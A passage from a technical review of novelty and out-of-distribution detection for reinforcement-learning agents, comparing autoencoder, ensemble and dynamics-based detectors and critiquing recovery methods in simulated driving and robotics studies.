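The results for minor changes look suspicious. On Pusher, DEEDEE had an AUROC of 0.84 or 0.85 for all five minor changes, although a 1% change barely affects the robot. It did no better on severe changes of any of the five types.

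Drift in the score over each episode could explain this. A change that starts at a random time and lasts until the end makes late steps abnormal more often than early ones. Suppose the "detector" just counted the steps since the start of the episode. With time running from 0 to 1, abnormal steps would have density $2t$ and normal steps $2(1-t)$. Pooling the steps of all episodes, the AUROC would be

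$$\int_0^1 2t\,(2t - t^2)\,dt = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83 .$$

That is close to DEEDEE's figures. The similarity does not prove that drift produced them, but ruling out drift would require a comparison with normal runs at the same time steps.

### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues use that correction in OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, which also includes an autoencoder. They test on LunarLander-v3, a simulation in which a small craft has to land by firing its engines. The agent observes eight numbers: two each for position and velocity, one each for tilt and rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. It has four possible actions, which are to fire one of three engines or none. Every run used the same trained policy.

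Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs of up to 500 steps for each of nine faults. Every fault started at step 166. They added five faults to the recordings after the flight: sensor noise, missing readings, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all readings, and delayed observations. The other four acted during the flight, so the agent could respond to them: a stuck engine command, larger movements at every step, larger movements only when the main engine fires, and movements that grow gradually.

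Averaged over the nine faults, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic dynamics ensemble | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
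| Divergence of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

The autoencoder ranked fifth of eight detectors by AUROC and was not the best on any fault. With the threshold set to catch 95% of abnormal steps, its false-positive rate ranged from 3% on its easiest fault to 95% on its hardest, which is no better than chance. Even the best detectors would be poor alarms at this threshold, since they would flag more than a third of normal steps.

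The best detector depended strongly on the fault:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Missing readings | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
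| Larger movements | Dynamics ensemble | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradually growing movements | Dynamics ensemble | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Delayed observations | Dynamics ensemble | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Larger movements with the main engine only | Dynamics ensemble | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The dynamics ensemble ranked abnormal steps above normal ones more reliably than any other detector, but it had the longest average delay before raising an alarm. The delay was long because Mittag and colleagues set the ensemble's threshold to the highest score on held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. For the last fault, its delay averaged 334 steps, the longest possible, so it never raised an alarm in any run.

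Suppose the normal score is 1 on most steps but reaches 10 at touchdown, and a fault raises the usual score from 1 to 3. The abnormal score is then higher than the normal one at almost every time step, so the AUROC is close to 1. But if the threshold is set at the maximum normal score of 10, the alarm never goes off. Haider and colleagues had found the same weakness on HalfCheetah, whose longer episodes produced more normal scores and therefore a higher maximum.

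A short delay can also be misleading. If a detector raises false alarms independently on 1% of normal steps, its first alarm comes after slightly less than 100 steps on average, even when there is no fault. The cumulative sum was the fastest detector for the main-engine fault, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.47, so its early alarms were probably luck. The same may be true of some of the autoencoder's alarms, so its average of 130 steps is not good evidence that it responds faster than the dynamics ensemble.

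These results are only indirect evidence about pixel error, because the autoencoder received a few state numbers instead of images. Images contain far more repetition for an autoencoder to learn, as well as texture and lighting that can distort the error. None of the nine faults puts an unfamiliar object in view, which is what the driving example's autoencoder was meant to detect. Prediction was also easier for the dynamics ensemble than it would be with a camera, which would require predicting images or their codes. Results from one policy in one simulated task can't establish a general ranking.

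### When the networks agree and are wrong

Ensemble and dropout estimates also come from neural networks, and may also fail far from the training data. Members of an ensemble usually share an architecture and much of their training data, so they may make the same mistake.

Hein and colleagues' result for ReLU networks shows how the members of an ensemble can agree on an unfamiliar input. Far enough along a ray $\alpha x$, each member's output is a linear function of $\alpha$, $\alpha\langle v_m, x\rangle + a_m$. The disagreement eventually grows if the slopes $\langle v_m, x\rangle$ differ, but members with nearly equal slopes can keep agreeing for a long way. If the members output action probabilities, each one's top probability approaches 1 under the conditions of that result, so their disagreement approaches zero when they all favour the same action.

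Dropout has a different weakness. In a single linear layer with weights $w_i$ and inputs $h_i$, where each input stays on with probability $q$ and is divided by $q$ to keep the average unchanged, the output variance is

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2 .$$

The dropout variance depends on the size of the inputs, not on how many training images resembled the current one. If an unfamiliar image halves every $h_i$, the variance falls to a quarter. Deeper networks behave in more complicated ways, but a plain unfamiliar image could still produce a low dropout variance, much as it produces a low pixel error. Lütjens and colleagues acknowledge that dropout can be overconfident on novel observations, which is one reason they combined it with an ensemble.

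Haider and colleagues' results seem to support the objection to ensembles. When they scored states by the variance of the dynamics ensemble's predictions, the AUROC was 0.49 on Cartpole, 0.70 on HalfCheetah, 0.74 on Pusher and 0.48 on Reacher. When they used the prediction error instead, the AUROCs were 0.96, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.89, in the same order. They suspect that the networks often made similar, overconfident mistakes on abnormal states.

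At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The ensemble's variance depends only on the current state and the chosen action, and both can be familiar when the dynamics change. With worn brakes, the networks would all predict a normal stop, as they should given their inputs, and only the outcome would reveal the problem. The low AUROC therefore does not show that ensembles fail on unfamiliar inputs.

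The driving test is better evidence on that point. In extreme weather, the ensemble of 5 detected every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were correct, so its problem was false alarms rather than false confidence. The test used only one simulator and networks trained by imitation, and all the members might still be confidently wrong on a different kind of novelty. But an autoencoder's error isn't guaranteed to be high far from its training data either, since it can reconstruct a distant input perfectly.

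### Choosing and combining signals

Reconstruction error is a reasonable first choice for detecting unfamiliar scenery or a large, distinct new object when the designer has only normal images. If the designer can also train several networks to imitate the policy, their disagreement is worth testing against reconstruction error, because the networks may still agree under a strange sky that does not affect the steering. A small ensemble is fast enough for this, and the driving results support ensembles more than dropout.

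Time-series features have the strongest results for noisy or missing sensor readings. A dynamics ensemble suits changes in how actions affect the environment, provided the designer chooses its threshold carefully and can wait to see an action's outcome. None of the eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench reliably detected delayed observations or a fault tied to one action.

Each signal misses different changes, so combining them seems sensible. Nasvytis and colleagues recommend using time-series features together with a dynamics ensemble, but did not test the combination. Grewal and colleagues expect that adding SelfOracle to dropout would not beat an ensemble, but they did not test this either.

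Some evidence supports narrower combinations. DEEDEE's two features together beat the better single feature in 17 of the 24 correlated-noise settings and tied with it in the other 7, though nine of the 17 gains were only 0.01. Adding a distance between codes to the reconstruction error improved detection on images. Römer and colleagues' monitor separated failures from harmless novelty better when it required both unfamiliar observations and scattered actions.

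The way a designer combines two alarms matters as much as the choice of alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and either one can trigger a response, the combined rate can be as high as 2%. If both must go off, and each independently detects 90% of abnormal cases, the pair detects only 81%. A fair test would hold the overall false-alarm rate fixed and check whether the pair still detects more abnormal cases than the better signal alone. None of these comparisons runs that test on pixel error combined with a dynamics ensemble, a pair that would cover both unfamiliar sights, such as a vending machine in the road, and changes in how the vehicle responds, such as worn brakes.

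## Using the error to choose what the agent does next

An alarm prevents an accident only if it changes what the agent does. The simplest change is to hand control to a fallback policy, a cautious controller that does not rely on the learned policy. Handing over control does not require premise 5, but the driving example does, because it has no fallback and uses the error itself to choose actions.

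### Switching to a cautious controller

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) built a robot that navigates using a neural network to predict collisions from camera images. An ordinary autoencoder checks whether the input is novel. If it is, the robot stops using the network's predictions and reverts to a safe prior behaviour. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy.

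At constant deceleration, a robot that drives 50% faster needs 2.25 times the distance to stop. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, explains that conventional planners avoid the risk of not stopping in time by keeping the robot within the parts of the map it has already observed. The network allows higher speeds because it predicts collisions beyond those parts, and the autoencoder limits the use of these predictions to places that resemble the training data.

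False alarms only slow the robot down. If 90% of a route is familiar, the robot takes 30% less time than the baseline at Richter and Roy's speeds. If false alarms slow it down on a fifth of the familiar part, it still takes 24% less. A late alarm is more serious, because the fallback then takes over a robot that is already moving faster than the fallback would ever drive it.

The fallback also lets the robot collect training data safely in new places. Using automatic labeling, Richter could deploy the system with no training and let it expand its set of familiar environments. The collision network and the autoencoder have to learn from the new images together, because if only the autoencoder did, the alarms would stop before the collision predictions had improved.

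Maguire and colleagues object that fixed rules, and recovery policies learned for specific dangers, may not suit an unforeseen event, especially one that develops quickly. Their system therefore works out a response during the emergency.

### How the emergency response searches for an action

Once the alarm goes off, the response module controls the car for 30 time steps. Each action consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is 0 for full braking, 0.5 for coasting and 1 for full throttle, and the second runs from full left to full right, with 0.5 for straight ahead. At every step, the module does the following:

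1. It smooths the recent reconstruction errors to reduce noise and computes their rate of change, $\dot e_i = \tilde e_i - \tilde e_{i-1}$, where $\tilde e_i$ is the smoothed error at step $i$.
2. It pairs this rate with the action that came before it, and makes older rates count as worse than they were.
3. It fits a model that estimates the rate for any possible action, including untried ones.
4. It picks the action with the best combination of a low estimated rate and high uncertainty.
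5. The car carries out the action, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

The module uses the error's rate of change because the error may rise near an obstacle whatever the car does. In that case, braking makes the error rise more slowly until it levels off.

The model in the third step is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar actions have similar effects. For an action $a$, it gives an estimate and a variance:

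$$\mu(a) = \mathbf{k}\,\mathbf{K}^{-1}\,\dot{\mathbf{e}}, \qquad \sigma^2(a) = k(a,a) - \mathbf{k}\,\mathbf{K}^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}^{\top}$$

Here $\dot{\mathbf{e}}$ lists the rates measured so far, $\mathbf{k}$ holds the covariance between $a$ and each tried action, and $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances among the tried actions, with the measurement noise added. Before the first measurement, the estimate is 0 for every action. Maguire and colleagues set both the starting variance and the noise to 0.01, so the first measurement moves the estimate for that action halfway from 0 to the measured rate. If coasting straight ahead gives a rate of 4, the estimate is 2 for coasting again, 1.2 for an action whose correlation with coasting is 0.6, and 0 for an uncorrelated action.

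The fourth step uses an upper-confidence rule. Since low rates are good here, the module in effect chooses the action that maximises

$$-\mu(a) + \sqrt{\beta_i\,\sigma^2(a)}.$$

The paper prints the rule with a plus sign in front of $\mu$, which would favour rising errors unless the program reverses the sign elsewhere. The factor $\beta_i$ makes the module explore by rewarding uncertain actions. It equals $0.07 - 0.0028\,i^2$, which falls from 0.07 at the start to 0 at step 5. Exploration is therefore meant to end after a quarter of a second, in which a car at 20 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

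The penalty on a measured rate that is $\tau$ steps old is $6.15 \ln \tau + 0.1$, which gives 0.1 after one step, 4.4 after two and 10.0 after five. If the program adds the penalty to the rate, as seems intended, an action that lowered the error by 2 five steps ago counts as if it had raised the error by 8. This could prolong the exploration, because when every tried action has a positive penalised rate, an untried action with an estimate of 0 ranks above all of them, even with $\beta_i = 0$.

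The effect of one action is also hard to detect from one image. Suppose the car is 8 metres from an obstacle that adds 10 points to the error, and that this amount grows with the obstacle's area in the image. One frame later, the obstacle adds 10.73 points if the car coasts and 10.71 if it brakes at 6 m/s². Normal errors on the first scene's road vary by several points, so this difference is far too small to notice. Over half a second, braking shortens the distance travelled by 0.75 metres, which is easier to detect, but by then the module may have tried ten different actions.

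### How often the car avoided the obstacle

Maguire and colleagues compared the method with a response that picked random values for both parts of the action at every step. These are the percentages of runs without a collision:

| Obstacle | Method, 20 km/h | Random, 20 km/h | Method, 30 km/h | Random, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car | 80 | 10 | 82 | 5 |
| Garbage container | 65 | 20 | 90 | 25 |
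| Motorcycle | 75 | 35 | 75 | 10 |
| Red car | 75 | 50 | 80 | 25 |
| Vending machine | 75 | 25 | 85 | 70 |
| Blue car, on a curve | 45 | 5 | 55 | 40 |
| Cash machine, on a curve | 75 | 30 | 70 | 25 |
| Orange car, on a curve | 70 | 25 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Street sign, on a curve | 80 | 15 | 57.5 | 17.5 |
| Average | 71 | 24 | 68.8 | 25 |

Without any response, the car hit the obstacle every time. The method did better than random actions in every scene at both speeds, and the average gap is much too large to be due to chance. The results for single scenes are less certain because most scenes had only 20 runs. A success rate of 75% in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 51% and 91%.

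The results at the two speeds are not directly comparable, because the experimenters started the response by hand at 30 km/h. In the five scenes not marked as curves, the method's average success rose from 74% at the lower speed to 82% at the higher one. Going faster should not make an obstacle easier to avoid, so the manual start may have given the car more room than the automatic alarm did. Maguire and colleagues do not give the distance at which they started the response.

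In the four curve scenes, the average fell from 68% to 52%. The paper explains that a car on a bend may need to steer much harder, depending on which way it swerves, and that smaller obstacles leave more room for error. It also describes some of the failures as sensible manoeuvres that almost worked.

### What plain braking would have done

At 20 km/h, the average alarm left the car about 8 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to react. The response lasts 1.5 seconds, so the search has to find a good action well before it ends.

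Braking as hard as possible would require no search. At 6 m/s², the car would stop from 20 km/h in 2.6 metres, with more than 5 metres to spare. Even gentle braking at 2 m/s² would stop it in 7.7 metres. If the 8 metres are measured between the centres of the two cars, the free gap may be only about 4 metres, which is still enough for hard braking. Hard braking alone would therefore probably have avoided most of the collisions at 20 km/h, except in runs where the alarm came unusually late. Full braking was one of the module's actions, but Maguire and colleagues did not test it as a response by itself.

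The random response is a weak comparison. If it draws its values evenly from the whole range, left and right steering largely cancel over 30 steps, leaving an average typically within about a tenth of full lock from straight ahead. Braking and throttle would also each average a quarter of full strength. The car would mostly continue towards the obstacle while jerking about, so almost any steady manoeuvre would do better. Picking one random action and holding it for all 30 steps would be a fairer comparison.

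Maguire and colleagues say they wanted to show that lowering the error can lead to safe actions without knowledge of the obstacle, not to build the best obstacle avoidance for a car. They could test that claim by giving the same program errors recorded in a different run. If the success rate stayed near 71%, the benefit would come not from the error but from some other part of the procedure, such as its tendency to hold or change an action.

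In the first scene, the errors rose more slowly and levelled off at a lower value with the method than with random actions or no actions. Maguire and colleagues take this as a sign that the car had reached a more familiar and safer state. But a car that avoids an obstacle for any reason has less of it in view, so the lower error could be a result of the successful manoeuvre rather than its cause.

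### Whether lower error means less danger

Premise 5 says that actions that lower the error reduce the danger. It does not have to hold for every image. It has to rank the actions available at that moment correctly, so that the one with the lowest error is also among the safest. In front of a vending machine, the ranking depends on what else is nearby:

| Manoeuvre | Reconstruction error | Danger |
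|---|---|---|
| Brake and stop in the lane | Rises, then stays high | Falls |
| Swerve into an empty lane | Falls | Falls |
| Swerve into a lane with an ordinary car approaching | Falls | Rises |
| Turn towards a smooth wall | Falls | Rises |
| Keep driving but point the camera at the sky | Probably falls | Stays the same or rises |

The module would choose the empty lane if there was one, and it might brake if every other action made the error rise faster. But stopping is the safest choice in most of these situations, and it leaves a large unfamiliar object in the middle of the image, which can keep the error high. Using the error's rate of change helps, since it falls to zero when the car stops, but a swerve that makes the error fall would still score better.

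The wall is a problem because the decoder can easily redraw plain surfaces. Suppose pixel intensities run from 0 to 255 and the empty street has a mean squared error of 26. If the decoder redraws the wall to within 2 levels at every pixel, a frame filled by the wall has an error of at most 4. The error would then be far lower just before the agent hits the wall than on an ordinary drive.

In the driving example, lower error coincided with greater safety for several reasons. The obstacle caused most of the extra error. The camera was fixed to the car and pointed forward, so steering the obstacle out of view usually also took it out of the car's path. Each scene had one stationary obstacle, and the autoencoder had trained on the streets visible on either side of it. Maguire and colleagues note that the error dropped sharply when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the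 image. There was no oncoming car in that lane to test whether the manoeuvre was safe as well as familiar.

These conditions do not hold for every agent. In another of the paper's examples, a worker puts a hand into the workspace of a vision-guided robot arm. If the camera hangs above the workspace, the arm can lower the error by moving over the hand and hiding it. Climbing works for the aircraft that flies too low because higher air is both familiar and safe. If the aircraft were running out of fuel and its policy had never learned to land, climbing would still lead to familiar views, but landing would be safer.

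An experimenter can test premise 5 directly in a simulator by returning to the moment of each alarm, trying a fixed set of manoeuvres from there, and recording the error and outcome of each. The test should include scenes with oncoming traffic and walls, and measure how often the manoeuvre with the lowest error also avoids collisions.

### Planning with predicted error

The response module has to try actions in the real situation to find out how they affect the error, whereas a planner with a world model can predict the effect before the agent acts. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use such a planner for a simulated robot arm that arranges small particles, a rope or a cloth to match a goal image.

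The planner draws many random action sequences, predicts the result of each, keeps the cheapest ones and draws new sequences close to them. It repeats this until the sequences converge. A VAE redraws each predicted state, which is a set of image features and not a picture, and its error becomes part of the cost:

$$L = L_g + w\sum_i L_r^{(i)}$$

$L_g$ is the difference between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r^{(i)}$ is the reconstruction error of the predicted state after action $i$, and $w$ is the weight given to familiarity. Suppose one plan ends at a distance of 1 from the goal with errors that add up to 10, and another ends at a distance of 2 with errors that add up to 4. With a weight of 0.125, the costs are 2.25 and 2.5, so the planner picks the first plan. With a weight of 0.25, the costs are 3.5 and 3, so it picks the second.

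Jing and Boularias deliberately trained on small datasets so that the world model would have gaps. They measured how far the particles of the final arrangement were from those of the goal, averaged over five scenes, so lower values are better:

| Task | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
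| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7%, 27% and 42%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the best weight differs between tasks and the paper doesn't mention using separate scenes to choose it. The cloth results also rise and fall as the weight increases, which suggests that results from only five scenes are very noisy. Still, every weight above zero improved the rope and cloth results.

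This planner needs a weaker assumption than premise 5. The penalty is useful if the world model's predictions are more accurate for familiar states, because the plan is then more likely to work as predicted. Nothing in these tasks was dangerous, so the results do not show that familiar plans are safer. The planner also measures the error only on predicted states, so it can still be misled if the world model predicts a familiar state when the real one would be unfamiliar.

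Too large a weight on the reconstruction error can prevent the robot from doing its task. A push that misses the rope leaves the scene as familiar as before, so it could become the best-scoring plan. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states, and suggest that the goal has too little influence when the weight is high.

### Learning to return to familiar states

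Some methods train an agent to return to familiar states after leaving them. *SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a four-legged robot that has never fallen over in training. If someone knocks it onto its back, its walking policy is useless and it first has to learn to turn over.

The experimenters tested this kind of situation with four simulated walking and running robots. A normally trained agent controlling the "half cheetah" earned an average return of 11,896, but −635 when it started in an unfamiliar position. For the four-legged "ant", the return fell from 5,555 to 0.86. The other two robots lost about 78% and 86% of their returns. These results strongly support premise 3, although the experimenters chose starting positions that the robots had never learned to handle.

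To teach the agent to recover, Kim and colleagues replace its usual reward with one for approaching familiar states. They measure unfamiliarity by Monte Carlo dropout in the policy's own encoder instead of by reconstruction error. They divide the variance of each entry by its highest value in training, which gives values $u_1, \dots, u_d$, and combine these into one distance:

$$d_u = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\sum_i u_i}$$

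With two entries of 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.5 but $d_u$ is 0.82, because $d_u$ gives more weight to the more uncertain entry. The pixel error is a plain average, so it gives no extra weight to pixels with large errors.

The reward for each step in an unfamiliar state is proportional to $-d_u$ of the next state. The agent earns its ordinary reward again once it returns to familiar states. An extra term, weighted by $1 - d_u$, keeps its policy close to the original so that learning to turn over does not make it forget how to walk. Kim and colleagues report that these agents needed less experience to recover than agents that continued ordinary training.

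Here, returning to familiar states is close to what the designer wants, because the robot must be upright to walk and it can walk in all its familiar states. But the robot learns to return through further training, so the method cannot help with an obstacle 1.4 seconds away.

Other methods learn in advance how to return to familiar states. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) adds a recovery policy to a robot arm that learned from demonstrations. The policy estimates how dense the training data are around the current state and overrides the agent when the density is too low. The encoder is trained so that when the arm moves, the code moves correspondingly. The slope of the density then gives the direction the arm should move, without the trial and error that the driving example needs.

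Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a similar preference into the policy itself. The policy takes into account both the long-term reward and whether the training data are likely to cover the next state. Both methods assume that the data contain mostly good behaviour. If the data included many crashes, the states just before a crash would also be familiar.

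### Finding out where the unfamiliar thing is

A single error for the whole image does not show which side of the road an obstacle is on. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) describes a recovery method for walking robots that uses this kind of location information. The robots' policies learned to navigate by imitation. The novelty score measures how far the code inside the policy lies from the standard normal distribution, and a second calculation produces a heatmap of the image regions that raised the score.

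The recovery rule divides the heatmap into left, centre and right. If the left or right part is unfamiliar, the robot turns the opposite way. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the score is still high after a set number of attempts, the robot stops and asks for help. Backing up is a sensible way to use familiarity because it returns the robot to places where it has just been and nothing went wrong.

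Wang and colleagues tested this rule on a real four-legged robot against one that picked among the same recovery actions at random. In 20 runs with each version, a person or object suddenly appeared nearby, and the robot detected it in 18. It recovered in 17 of those 18 runs with the heatmap and in 11 with random choices. When clutter trapped the robot, it got out in 15 of 20 runs with the heatmap and 11 of 20 with random choices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

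The random version is a stronger baseline than the one in the driving example, because all its actions are plausible responses. It worked more than half the time, so much of the benefit seems to come from having a short list of cautious actions. In some of the cluttered scenes, the heatmap highlighted the wrong region and the robot turned back into the trap, which matters for premise 5.

Pixel errors would probably have been a worse guide. In a separate test on 180 recordings, Wang and colleagues compared two scores from the same trained VAE and found that the distance of the code from the normal distribution detected failures better than the reconstruction error did. The pixel errors tended to highlight fine texture and missed some blocked paths that had few visual features. A robot that turned away from the regions with the highest pixel error might therefore walk into a door while avoiding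 a bush.

Sometimes no movement can help. When the cameras went black, every direction looked equally unfamiliar, and the robot correctly asked for help in all 20 runs. The car in the driving example cannot end its search this way, so with a broken camera it could try one manoeuvre after another for 1.5 seconds.

### Detecting a change without knowing how to respond

A permanent change in the agent's body also leaves no familiar state to return to. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the torso of a simulated two-legged walker three or five times as heavy. The agent controlled the walker from images and planned with a world model. A detector based on image codes recognised these changes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

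Detecting the change did little to improve the walking. Zhao added a penalty for unfamiliar states to the planner, but the planner did not choose better actions. A large distance from the training data does not show whether the walker should adjust its hip or its knee, in which direction or by how much.

This seems to contradict the results for rope and cloth because the situations are different. The rope behaves normally, and the planner can choose between plans that resemble the world model's training data and plans that don't. The walker stays too heavy whatever it does, so avoiding unfamiliar states gives it no useful goal. An obstacle in the road is more like the rope case if the car has a clear lane beside it, and more like the walker case if the obstacle blocks the whole road.

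Fine-tuning the controller lowered its return in normal conditions by 20 to 50 points, and applying a single correction in all conditions lowered it by 410. Zhao got better results by leaving the controller unchanged and training a separate correction for each kind of change. A frozen network that encodes recent images selects which correction to use, if any. These corrections raised the return by 5 to 8 points, from about 26, without significantly affecting normal performance. The gain is reliable but small, since the same controller gets a return of about 935 when only the friction is lower.

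A correction for weaker joints lowered the return by 17 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. Performance with weak joints varied so much between runs that comparing good and bad runs showed little about which actions helped. The experiments cover two simulated bodies and mostly changes in mass, so other agents may be easier to correct.

*SEVI* (2026) separates the two decisions for robots that learn in the real world. High epistemic uncertainty triggers a recovery policy, but the reward for training that policy depends only on predicted safety risk. For each task, the policy learns from 150 to 200 recordings of a person steering the robot out of near-failures. A car built this way could use reconstruction error to decide when to intervene and still choose to stop in front of a vending machine rather than turn towards a wall. However, it would need accurate risk predictions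 in unfamiliar scenes, where risk is hardest to predict.
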